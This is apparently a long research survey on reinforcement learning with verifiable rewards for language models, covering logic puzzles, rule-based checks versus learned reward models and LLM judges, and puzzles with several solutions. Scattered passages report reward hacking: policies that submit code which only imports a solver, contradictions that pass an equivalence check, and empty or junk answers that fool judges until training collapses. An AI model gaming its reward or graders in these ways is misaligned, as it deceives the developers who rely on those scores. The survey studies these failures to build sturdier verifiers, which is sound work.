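The penalty for wrong answers is there because a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no puzzles right. If a model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)(1+\varepsilon)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $-\varepsilon/2$, slightly worse than the 0 for admitting ignorance. For a question with $n$ options, a penalty of $1/(n-1) + \varepsilon$ has the same effect.

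Group-relative training limits the penalty's effect. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so a group with only scores of 1 and $-1-\varepsilon$ gets the same advantages as if those scores were 1 and 0. Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, the penalty can therefore discourage guessing only in groups where at least one answer is "I don't know".

The equivalence reward addresses code that encodes a puzzle incorrectly but still gets the right answer. Suppose a puzzle has ten conditions and the model's code omits one. If all ten can hold together, so can the remaining nine, and the solver still returns the correct "yes". Sun and Meel use Z3 to search for an assignment that satisfies one formula but not the other. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

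This check is much weaker when the correct answer is "no". Any two formulas that nothing can satisfy are logically equivalent, so code stating only "A and not A" would earn the full point on every impossible puzzle. A model could earn that point by writing a contradiction whenever it was about to answer "no".

Sun and Meel trained the 9-billion-parameter model three times in each setup and tested it on 525 new puzzles:

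| Training | Correct answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | |
| Imitation only | 70.0% | |
| Imitation, then the full reward | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| The full reward without imitation | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| Imitation, then no equivalence reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| Imitation, then a free choice of solver | 97.0% | 93.9% |

The starting score of 14.1% is far below what a coin toss would get because the parser could read fewer than 20% of the untrained model's answers. More than 70% of the readable answers must have been correct, so much of the rise to 97.2% may reflect the model learning where to put its answer. The increase from 70.0% to 97.2% is the fairest measure of what the reward added. Without the imitation stage, the model learned little more from the reward than to give readable guesses.

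When Sun and Meel removed the equivalence reward, some models learned to submit code that only imported Z3 and printed a message saying so. This still earned the 0.1 reward for code that runs. That reward was meant to encourage use of the solver, but the program that assigned it checked only that the code ran without errors and named the right solver.

Assigning the model one of five solvers at random, rather than letting it choose, made almost no difference on the puzzles used for training. When it could choose, over 99% of its code used Z3. On *Enigmata*'s puzzles, accuracy was 59.9% with random assignment and 52.7% with free choice, compared with 33.9% for the untrained model. *Enigmata* is an imperfect test here because 120 of its 1,901 test puzzles are crosswords or come from the two tasks whose verifiers needed repair, but these are too few to explain the gain.

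### What a before-and-after comparison can show

These runs show that a score for the final answer can be enough to teach a model to solve new puzzles of the kind it practised, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at the start. Xie and colleagues' model went from 1% to 67% on eight-person puzzles. That gain is hard to explain any other way, since better formatting could not produce it.

Comparing a model before and after training doesn't show which part of the training caused the gain. The model may have learned the answer format, benefited from imitation before the reinforcement learning began, or had more practice at writing long answers. Sun and Meel could separate some of these causes by removing one part of the training at a time, as could Liu and colleagues by running the same training without the puzzles.

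A control is even more important for the gains in mathematics. Xie et al. and Liu et al. both started from Qwen2.5 models, and a Qwen2.5 mathematics model improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards. Training on the same logic puzzles with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on checking the answers. To learn whether a rule check is better than a learned reward model, researchers would have to train on the same puzzles with each.

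### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes them more likely to produce, on the first try, answers they could already find with many tries. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If RLVR only makes those answers more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays the same or falls.

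*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025) and several others who also saw trained models do worse than their base models at large $k$. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that if a model never produces a correct answer, this type of training has nothing to reinforce. It also cites evidence that imitating a stronger model does raise pass@k.

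The theoretical argument is sound for a single puzzle, but training on one puzzle changes weights the model uses on others. So a model can improve on eight-person puzzles by training on smaller ones, even if it never solves an eight-person puzzle during training.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a model at 13 points during its training. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Simple classifiers trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity worked about equally well at every point, which suggests that the model did not get better at representing errors. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the knowledge was in the model from the start. That is plausible for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve in 256 tries,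 but pass@256 rose slightly, and others have taken the opposite result as evidence for sharpening.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It reports that continued training on problems the model already solves lowers pass@256, which can hide real gains on other problems. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, and training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. But failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average would still have a 77% chance of failing all 256.

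Models' internal features also provide some evidence of new ability. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no measurable role in a model's mathematical reasoning early in training but had a clear role by the end.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that models build new solutions by getting better at steps they can already do. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. If a puzzle needs 20 correct steps in a row and each step succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 27,000 tries, so a model given 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises each step to 95%, the solution succeeds 36% of the time. The model now solves puzzles it practically never solved before, although training only made each step more reliable. On this account, the two sides are partly describing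 the same change, one at the level of single steps and the other at the level of whole solutions.

None of these studies tested the puzzle-trained models from *Logic-RL*, *SynLogic* or *SAT-RL*. Pass@k would be a poor measure for some of their puzzles, because repeated random guessing can solve them. 256 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the solution to an eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle, and a few guesses are enough for a yes-or-no puzzle.

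The puzzle runs provide indirect evidence that a model's starting ability matters. Liu and colleagues' smaller model stayed at zero on eight tasks, including Minesweeper, even after they made the puzzles easier, while the larger model improved across the full set. Sun and Meel's model needed imitation training before it could learn from the reward to use solvers well. Both results fit the view that a reward can strengthen and combine existing skills but does not easily create new ones.

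### Training on puzzles that a program can already solve

Kong and colleagues argue against trusting a neural network alone with tasks that have exact rules, checks that take little computation, and serious consequences for mistakes. Even if a network is right 99.9% of the time, the user can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is correct. They propose that the network generate an answer and a rule check test it, with a symbolic solver taking over if repeated attempts fail, so that every answer the user receives has passed an exact check.

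The guarantee is real, but Sudoku is an odd example of its benefits. Kong and colleagues estimate that the network takes about 10 milliseconds to suggest a grid. That is more than 200 times as long as their symbolic solver needs for the hardest puzzles, so using the solver alone would be faster. Combining the two makes more sense when the network has to read a photograph or a written description first.

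In that case, the network can mistranslate the puzzle. Kong and colleagues list this among the ways language models misuse solvers, along with ignoring the solver's result and answering without calling it. *SAT-RL* shows that training can reduce translation errors, but about 6% of the trained model's formulas still did not match the puzzle. Even a correct solver certificate for such a formula does not verify an answer to the puzzle.

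Zeng and colleagues give a different reason to train on these puzzles. They compare them to multiplication exercises, which pupils do by hand even though a calculator is faster and more reliable. Nobody needs the answers to the puzzles, and a mistake does no harm, so Kong and colleagues' condition about harmful mistakes doesn't apply. The purpose is to develop reasoning that helps on other tasks, so the argument depends on evidence that it does.

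Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and knights and knaves, and measured its performance on seven mathematics tests. Its average score rose from 44.51% to 48.17%. More than half of that increase came from one test, based on China's university entrance exam. On AIME, the model went from four correct answers out of 30 to six, while its scores fell on three of the other tests.

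Wong and colleagues also trained a separate model on each kind of puzzle. Training on Sudoku alone raised the average by 0.38 points, while training on zebra puzzles alone lowered it. None of the eight trained models improved on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and all eight got worse on Minerva-MATH. These results don't support Wong and colleagues' claim that the training makes models reason more robustly about mathematics in general.

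Sun and Meel found large gains on other puzzles and almost none in mathematics. On AIME 2025, their model was correct in 212 of 240 attempts, up from 208 before training. The model was already strong before training, so it had little room to improve, but learning to write solver code may also not help much with such problems.

Transfer to other logic tasks is therefore well supported, but transfer to mathematics is small or uncertain in most experiments with a suitable comparison. The best evidence for the exercise argument is Zeng and colleagues' comparison with DeepMath-103K. On programming, logic and two of the mathematics tests, their model did better than the other model, which had trained only on mathematics, and the two did about equally well on AIME. Zeng and colleagues' model had trained on 400 kinds of problem, and their experiments suggest that training on only one kind would have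 helped much less, however many puzzles it supplied.

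## Learned reward models compared with rule checks

*Logic-RL*, *SynLogic*, *Enigmata* and *SAT-RL* all used programs to score puzzle answers. A learned reward model learns how to score answers from examples instead of using written rules.

### Scores from ranked pairs

Most people find it easier to say which of two explanations is better than to give each a mark out of ten. The most common reward models therefore learn from pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the method from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Each answer $a$ has a score $r(a)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ is

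$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one explanation scores 2.0 and another 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that the first would win about 82 comparisons in 100.

To produce the scores, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then train it to reduce the loss

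$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If a person preferred the explanation that scored 2.0, the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If they preferred the other one, which had a probability of only 0.18, the loss is about 1.70. The gradient on the score difference is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so a preference that contradicts the model's ranking changes the model about four and a half times as much.

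Only the differences between a learned reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves the preference probabilities the same, so no particular score means "correct". This shift doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score, but a developer can't tell from a raw score whether an answer is acceptable.

The comparisons can come from people or from another model. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 66,000 pairs for its helpfulness model. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to counter position bias. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, since a reward model could otherwise learn to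 reward length.

### Scores from right and wrong labels

When answers are either right or wrong, developers can train an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability $p$ that an answer is correct. Its loss is $-\log p$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it isn't. Each answer needs only its own label, so developers don't need to pair it with another answer to the same question.

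In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for training a network to judge solutions, along with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They then trained a second network to predict these labels after every token. On new problems, the first model generated 100 solutions and the second selected the one it scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

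Cobbe and colleagues labeled their verifier's training solutions by comparing final answers with reference answers, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. They needed a trained verifier because a new problem has no stored answer to compare with, whereas a solution to a new Sudoku can be checked against the rules. An outcome model for Sudoku would learn from the rule check's results and could at best reproduce them, although it could also score unfinished grids.

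### Language models as judges

Developers can also use an existing language model to grade answers without training it further. The prompt contains the question, the answer to be graded and often a reference answer. The model may have to solve the problem itself if there is no reference, but otherwise it mainly has to decide whether two expressions, such as 45° and $\pi/4$, mean the same thing.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to score solutions. The verifier reads a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". A second version writes out its reasoning first and averages the score over 32 attempts. In one example, a solution is wrong because it overlooks that two streaming services cost $10 each. An ordinary classifier gave it a score of 0.999, while the verifier that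 reasoned first gave it 0.0015.

A verifier that writes text before its verdict is called generative, and one that only outputs a verdict or score is called discriminative.

### Side by side

| | Rule check | Reward model trained on pairs or labels | Language model judging against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the standard | the puzzle's rules, written as code | preferences, or right-and-wrong labels | a stored answer and a learned sense of what is equivalent to it |
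| Output | usually 0 or 1, but it can count broken rules | a graded score or a probability | yes or no, or the probability of "yes" |
| Typical error | accepts answers that break a missing rule, or rejects an unusual layout | overrates features that good answers had in its training data | accepts wrong or empty answers with a convincing form |
| Cost per answer | a few hundred steps for a Sudoku | one pass through a network | one pass, or a whole written argument |
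| Tasks covered | those with rules that a program can test | almost any task with enough examples | those with a known answer |
| Behaviour as the policy changes | applies the same rules to every new answer | can lose accuracy as answers move away from its training data | can meet new kinds of answer that fool it |

### What happens when a policy optimises a learned score

Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter verifier choose among many solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400, then began to fall. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Accuracy can't fall this way with a correct rule check, which rejects every wrong solution. A model that solves a puzzle once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of at least one success in 400 tries, and more tries can only raise that chance.

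Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human scores would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models on most of them. Then they optimised a policy against a small model and recorded the score from the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

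Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which measures how far optimisation has moved it. Two formulas fitted the true score well, one for choosing the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, the policy would be best at $d = 2.5$ and no better than at the start by $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

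Larger reward models and more data gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't help beyond stopping the policy earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Their analysis also explains why random noise alone is a poor explanation for the fall in the true score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose learned score is two points above average then has a true score that is, on average, one point above average. Optimisation therefore raises the true score by half as much as the learned score, but more optimisation never lowers it. For the true score to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the errors must be concentrated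 in the kinds of answer that optimisation favours.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. They proved that a policy with a KL budget of $K$, using $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

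where $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $q = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. A larger budget brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When the labels had no noise, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. A curve in $\log M$ did nearly as well for the smallest models, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. A rule check needs no comparisons, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

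*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models in its training on reasoning tasks. The team had observed that these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The team had no rules for scoring responses to general requests, so it used preference-based rewards for them. It added these rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

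### A test of both kinds in mathematics

Later work supports a narrower version of DeepSeek's concern. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the most complete comparison, first tested verifiers on fixed answers and then trained policies with them. In the paper, a "rule-based verifier" checks whether an answer matches a reference, with extra rules for recognising equivalent expressions.

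The fixed test had 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. When the three rule-based verifiers checked one strong model's mathematics answers, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The table shows the share of correct answers they accepted, and its last column covers a separate test on general science.

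| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly text matching | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The correct answers that verifiers missed were often in a different form from the reference, such as degrees instead of radians, or a binomial coefficient written as a fraction. Verifiers missed more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because those models solve complex problems whose answers are hard to match.

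They built hybrid verifiers for the training runs. The Hugging Face verifier checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked only the answers the verifier rejected. All runs used GRPO on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores below are from the best point of each run.

| Verifier used in training | Six maths tests, trained on DeepScaleR | Six maths tests, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science test, trained on science questions |
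|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | 57.3 | | |
| Rules, then general-verifier, a judge fine-tuned by another team | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the team's own fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the off-the-shelf judge raised the score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Training longer with rules alone didn't match that score, which suggests that the correct answers the rules missed had limited the policy's performance.

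Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that judge on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and fewer of its acceptances were wrong. Despite these gains, the training reward rose sharply around step 450 of the DeepScaleR run while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. That assessment later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The reward and GPT-4o's assessment also diverged around step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions. Comparing the two exposed the problem, which is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that a monitor needs information from outside the training record.

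The usual accuracy test missed this weakness because it contained ordinary attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues made a second test from 471 problems and 13 types of junk answer. Their fine-tuned judge accepted between 11% and 35% of the answers in each of the six types they highlight. xVerify, a discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters, accepted at most 1.1% of any of these six types. When they trained a policy with xVerify in the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

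Huang and colleagues suggest that a generative judge is easier to fool because junk in the answer can steer the reasoning it writes before its verdict. They advise using rules where rules are accurate and a hybrid where rules miss too much, with a discriminative model as the hybrid's second part. Little evidence from training supports the choice of a discriminative model. General-verifier is also generative and fine-tuned, and it beat the rules in all three columns. The off-the-shelf judge accepted up to 26% of some types of junk, yet the policy never exploited this, perhaps because it was too weak to discover the flaw. A stronger policy might discover it, so one run without exploitation doesn't show that a judge is safe.

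### Audited error rates

Small differences in how a program reads an answer can greatly affect whether it accepts that answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Across 307,420 verdicts, acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% among four verifiers given the same inputs. Two configurations of one library disagreed on about half the pairs. In one verifier's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was meant to handle.

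Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from many other audits:

| Verifier and task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak judge scoring medical answers by a list of criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% |
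| Weak judge scoring science answers by a list of criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% |

The first two rows come from the same study. $J$, which measures how much learning signal survives random errors, is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. The AceMath row shows that learned models are not always too generous. Rule-based verifiers can also accept wrong answers. One accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error.

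Some judges often accept answers with no content, a weakness that average error rates can hide. Gupta and Joshi cite tests that replaced the solution with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but policies do learn to exploit such weaknesses during training. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems with a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

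Developers can train a judge to reject known junk inputs. One team had seen false positives cause eight collapses across two datasets, and this training prevented all of them. A new search still found inputs that the resulting judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A judge's accuracy can also change with the model it assesses. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Their experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a judge would presumably also miss a larger share of wrong answers as a policy improves during training.

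### What carries over to puzzles

The main weakness of rule-based verifiers in mathematics is that they can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as an equivalent fraction. Sudoku mostly avoids this problem because each digit has one usual form, and a parser that keeps only digits can ignore spaces and commas. The parser could still fail if the model numbered its rows, because it would read the row numbers as part of the answer. The problem is greater in puzzles with answers in words. In a zebra puzzle, "the Norwegian" and "the man from Norway" are the same person, so the prompt has to specify which names to use.

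A hybrid can't help when the rule check has no such false negatives. If the check rejects only wrong grids, then only wrong grids reach the judge, and every one it accepts is a mistake. Suppose the policy solves one Sudoku in a thousand and the judge accepts just 1% of wrong grids. The hybrid would then reward about ten wrong grids for every correct one. Huang and colleagues' gain of 2.3 points is therefore no reason to add a judge to a working puzzle check.

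Judges can probably be exploited on logic puzzles too. The answers that fooled them on mathematics problems contained no mathematics, and such answers also fooled them on science questions. A language model that judges Sudoku grids could be just as vulnerable to an answer with no grid in it.

A learned verifier can come close to an exact check on a simple task, even when the problems are longer than those it trained on. In the closest comparison on puzzle-like tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested learned verifiers on sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of a list of words, both of which a short program can check. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words, then chose among solutions for lists of five or six. The version that reasoned first raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect verifier could have achieved from the same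 solutions.

That was a test of selection, though, and no policy was trained against the verifier. Han and colleagues' Game24 critic did guide training, and it failed once they stopped updating it. But the critic also passed gradients to the policy, so their experiment isn't a clean comparison of two rewards either.

### What learned models add

The strongest argument for learned reward models is that they can score answers that no rule can check. The safety reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

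Rubrics bring some of the structure of a rule check to such tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the risk of an overdose", and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one such judge and assessed the results with a panel of three others from different model families. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a weak judge on medical questions became less reliable as training went on. The share of its newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that didn't see the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had met more of the criteria without giving better answers overall, a problem that a better judge can't fix when the criteria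 are poor.

Learned reward models also give graded scores, so they can rank a group of answers even when all are wrong. As with partial credit from a rule check, this helps only if the ranking reflects real progress. A Sudoku checker can give partial credit without a learned model, so a learned score is more useful for half-written solutions or individual reasoning steps.

Benchmark accuracy isn't a reliable guide to which learned model to use. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based verifier on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy does matter at the extremes. In one study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the policy worse than before training, while those right at least 92%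 of the time improved it.

Hybrids of rule checks and learned models make the most sense where each part does something the other can't. In mathematics, a small model called TinyV rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, although its false-positive rate is unknown. For a program that teaches people Sudoku, a rule check could assess the grid and a learned model could assess how clearly the answer explains each move. If the explanation earned a reward only when the grid passed, the policy could still learn to write explanations that score well without being clear, but it couldn't earn a reward for a wrong grid by explaining it well.

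## Puzzles with several valid solutions

In a puzzle where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, suppose A says "B is a knight" and B says "A is a knight". If both are knights, both statements are true. If both are knaves, both statements are false. One cannot be a knight and the other a knave, because the knight would be lying by calling the knave a knight. The puzzle therefore has two equally valid solutions.

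### Why a grid network mixes the answers

A grid network would output one probability that A is a knight, $p$, and another that B is a knight, $q$. If its training data contain both solutions equally often, ordinary supervised training minimises

$$-\tfrac12\big(\log p + \log q\big) - \tfrac12\big(\log(1-p) + \log(1-q)\big)$$

The minimum is at $p = q = 0.5$. The network has then learned how often each person is a knight, but not that the two roles always match. If it draws each role separately, half of its answers are invalid because the roles differ. If it picks the more likely role for each person, tiny deviations from 0.5 determine the answer and can easily produce a mixed pair.

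Storing only one answer per puzzle doesn't solve this. *Proximal Targets* (Daimi, 2026) considers a network that can't predict which of a puzzle's solutions the dataset stores. The best it can do is output how often each value appears in each cell, and its loss can't fall below a fixed floor, however large the network is. For the two knights, the floor is 2 bits, one per person. For Daimi's Sudokus with 2 to 64 solutions, it averages 35.5 bits. A small network that repeatedly revises its draft solved 96% of the Sudokus with one solution and 2.5% of those with several. With four times as many parameters, it solved 2.4% of the Sudokus with several solutions.

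A reward for the whole answer behaves differently. If the grid network samples both roles and a rule check scores the pair, the expected reward is the probability of a matching pair:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

At $p = q = 0.5$ the slope is zero, but the balance is unstable. If $q$ rises to 0.6, the slope with respect to $p$ becomes $2q - 1 = 0.2$, so training raises $p$ as well, and both probabilities move towards the "both knights" solution. If the reward instead requires a match with a stored answer that is equally likely to be either solution, the expected reward is exactly half as large, so its gradient has the same direction and half the size. The invalid mixtures come from training the network to imitate the answers one cell at a time.

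### What a reference match does to valid answers

A reference match withholds the reward from most correct answers when a puzzle has many solutions, although it doesn't force a policy to mix them. Suppose a policy samples eight grids for such a Sudoku. One matches the stored solution and two break a rule. The other five are valid but differ from the stored solution, so they earn no reward.

| Sampled grid | Number | Advantage under a reference match | Advantage under a rule check |
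|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the stored solution | 1 | +2.65 | +0.58 |
| Another valid solution | 5 | −0.38 | +0.58 |
| Breaks a rule | 2 | −0.38 | −1.73 |

The reference match penalises each of the five valid alternatives as much as each of the two wrong grids. Training still favours valid grids overall because the one large positive advantage outweighs the five small penalties, but the valid grids' advantages add up to only about 0.76, compared with about 3.46 under the rule check.

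Rewarding only answers that match a single reference solution gives a weaker training signal as the number of valid solutions grows. If a Sudoku has 50 solutions and the policy always gives one of them at random, only 2% of its answers are rewarded. About 85% of groups of eight answers would receive no reward, so a policy that always solves the puzzle would appear to fail nearly every time.

The way a solver chooses the stored solution matters too. A solver that tries digits in a fixed order always returns the solution that comes first in that order. A network could learn to predict this solution, but that is harder than finding any valid solution. When Daimi trained a network to imitate a solver's first answer, the network solved 51.3% of the multi-solution Sudokus. The same network solved 98.8% when the training target was the valid solution nearest to its current draft. Both runs used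 supervised training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to training with rewards.

Partial credit for cells that match the stored solution can give a wrong grid a higher score than a valid one. Two solutions to the same Sudoku differ in at least four cells, so a valid alternative matches at most 77 of the stored solution's 81 cells and scores at most 0.95. If two cells with different digits are swapped in the stored solution, the grid breaks the rules but still matches 79 cells and scores 0.98.

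Zeng and colleagues avoid these problems by checking Sudoku answers against the rules, even though their generator has a complete solution. For their path-finding problem, the generator builds one path through all the points, then adds random links that may create others. The verifier gives full reward for any path through all the points. *Codoku* (2026) extends the approach to programs with blanks, which a model must fill so that the program produces a given output by a given sequence of steps. The generator has one solution, but the checker accepts any that meets the constraints.

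### One-of-many learning

Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, studied how to train grid networks on puzzles with several valid solutions. They began with a published Sudoku network trained only on puzzles with one solution. It solved 96% of single-solution puzzles but less than 25% of puzzles with several solutions.

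They define the task as follows. Each training example is a puzzle $x$ with a set $Y_x$ of some or all of its solutions. If $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the full set of solutions, the aim is to learn a function $f$ such that

$$f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}_x$$

for any puzzle $x$. The function needs to find only one solution, and it doesn't matter which.

The naive method adds up the loss against every listed solution, which produces the fifty-fifty result for the two knights. An older alternative, CC-Loss, maximises the total probability of the listed solutions. Nandwani and colleagues argue that CC-Loss has the same problem in networks that fill all cells at once. For the two knights, however, it maximises $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, so the fifty-fifty point is only an unstable equilibrium. CC-Loss also did far better than the naive method in their experiments.

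The first new method, MinLoss, computes the loss against each listed solution and trains only on the smallest. If $p = q = 0.6$, "both knights" has the smaller loss, so training raises both probabilities. This settles the tie, but the solution it selects early in training can be a bad choice.

Nandwani and colleagues illustrate the risk with a classifier that can learn only a single cut-off on a number line. Five training examples at 1 and one at −2 require the answer 1, while four examples at −1 accept either 0 or 1. Answering 1 everywhere would be right for all ten. But if the cut-off starts at 0, the classifier first answers 0 at −1, and MinLoss keeps training it on that answer because it is the valid one with the smallest loss. The cut-off settles at −0.55, so the classifier still gets the example at −2 wrong.

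SelectR adds a second network that chooses which solution to train on. This network receives the listed solutions and a prediction from a saved copy of the main network, and gives each solution a probability. It learns by policy gradient, and its reward for choosing a solution is the number of cells where that solution matches the main network's prediction. The main network then minimises its average loss over the solutions, weighted by these probabilities. SelectR therefore uses reinforcement learning to choose training targets, without a rule check. A simpler method, I-ExplR, chooses targets according to the main network's probabilities.

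The team tested the methods on three puzzles. In N-Queens, the network must add queens to a chessboard so that none attacks another. Futoshiki is a Latin square with "greater than" signs between some neighbouring cells. For these two puzzles, the test boards were one size larger than the training boards.

To make Sudokus with several solutions, the researchers removed one digit from puzzles with 17 printed digits, since no Sudoku with 16 digits has just one solution. They then added 1 to 18 digits while keeping more than one solution. These puzzles had about 14 solutions on average, and the training data listed at most five solutions for each. Half of all the Sudokus had a single solution.

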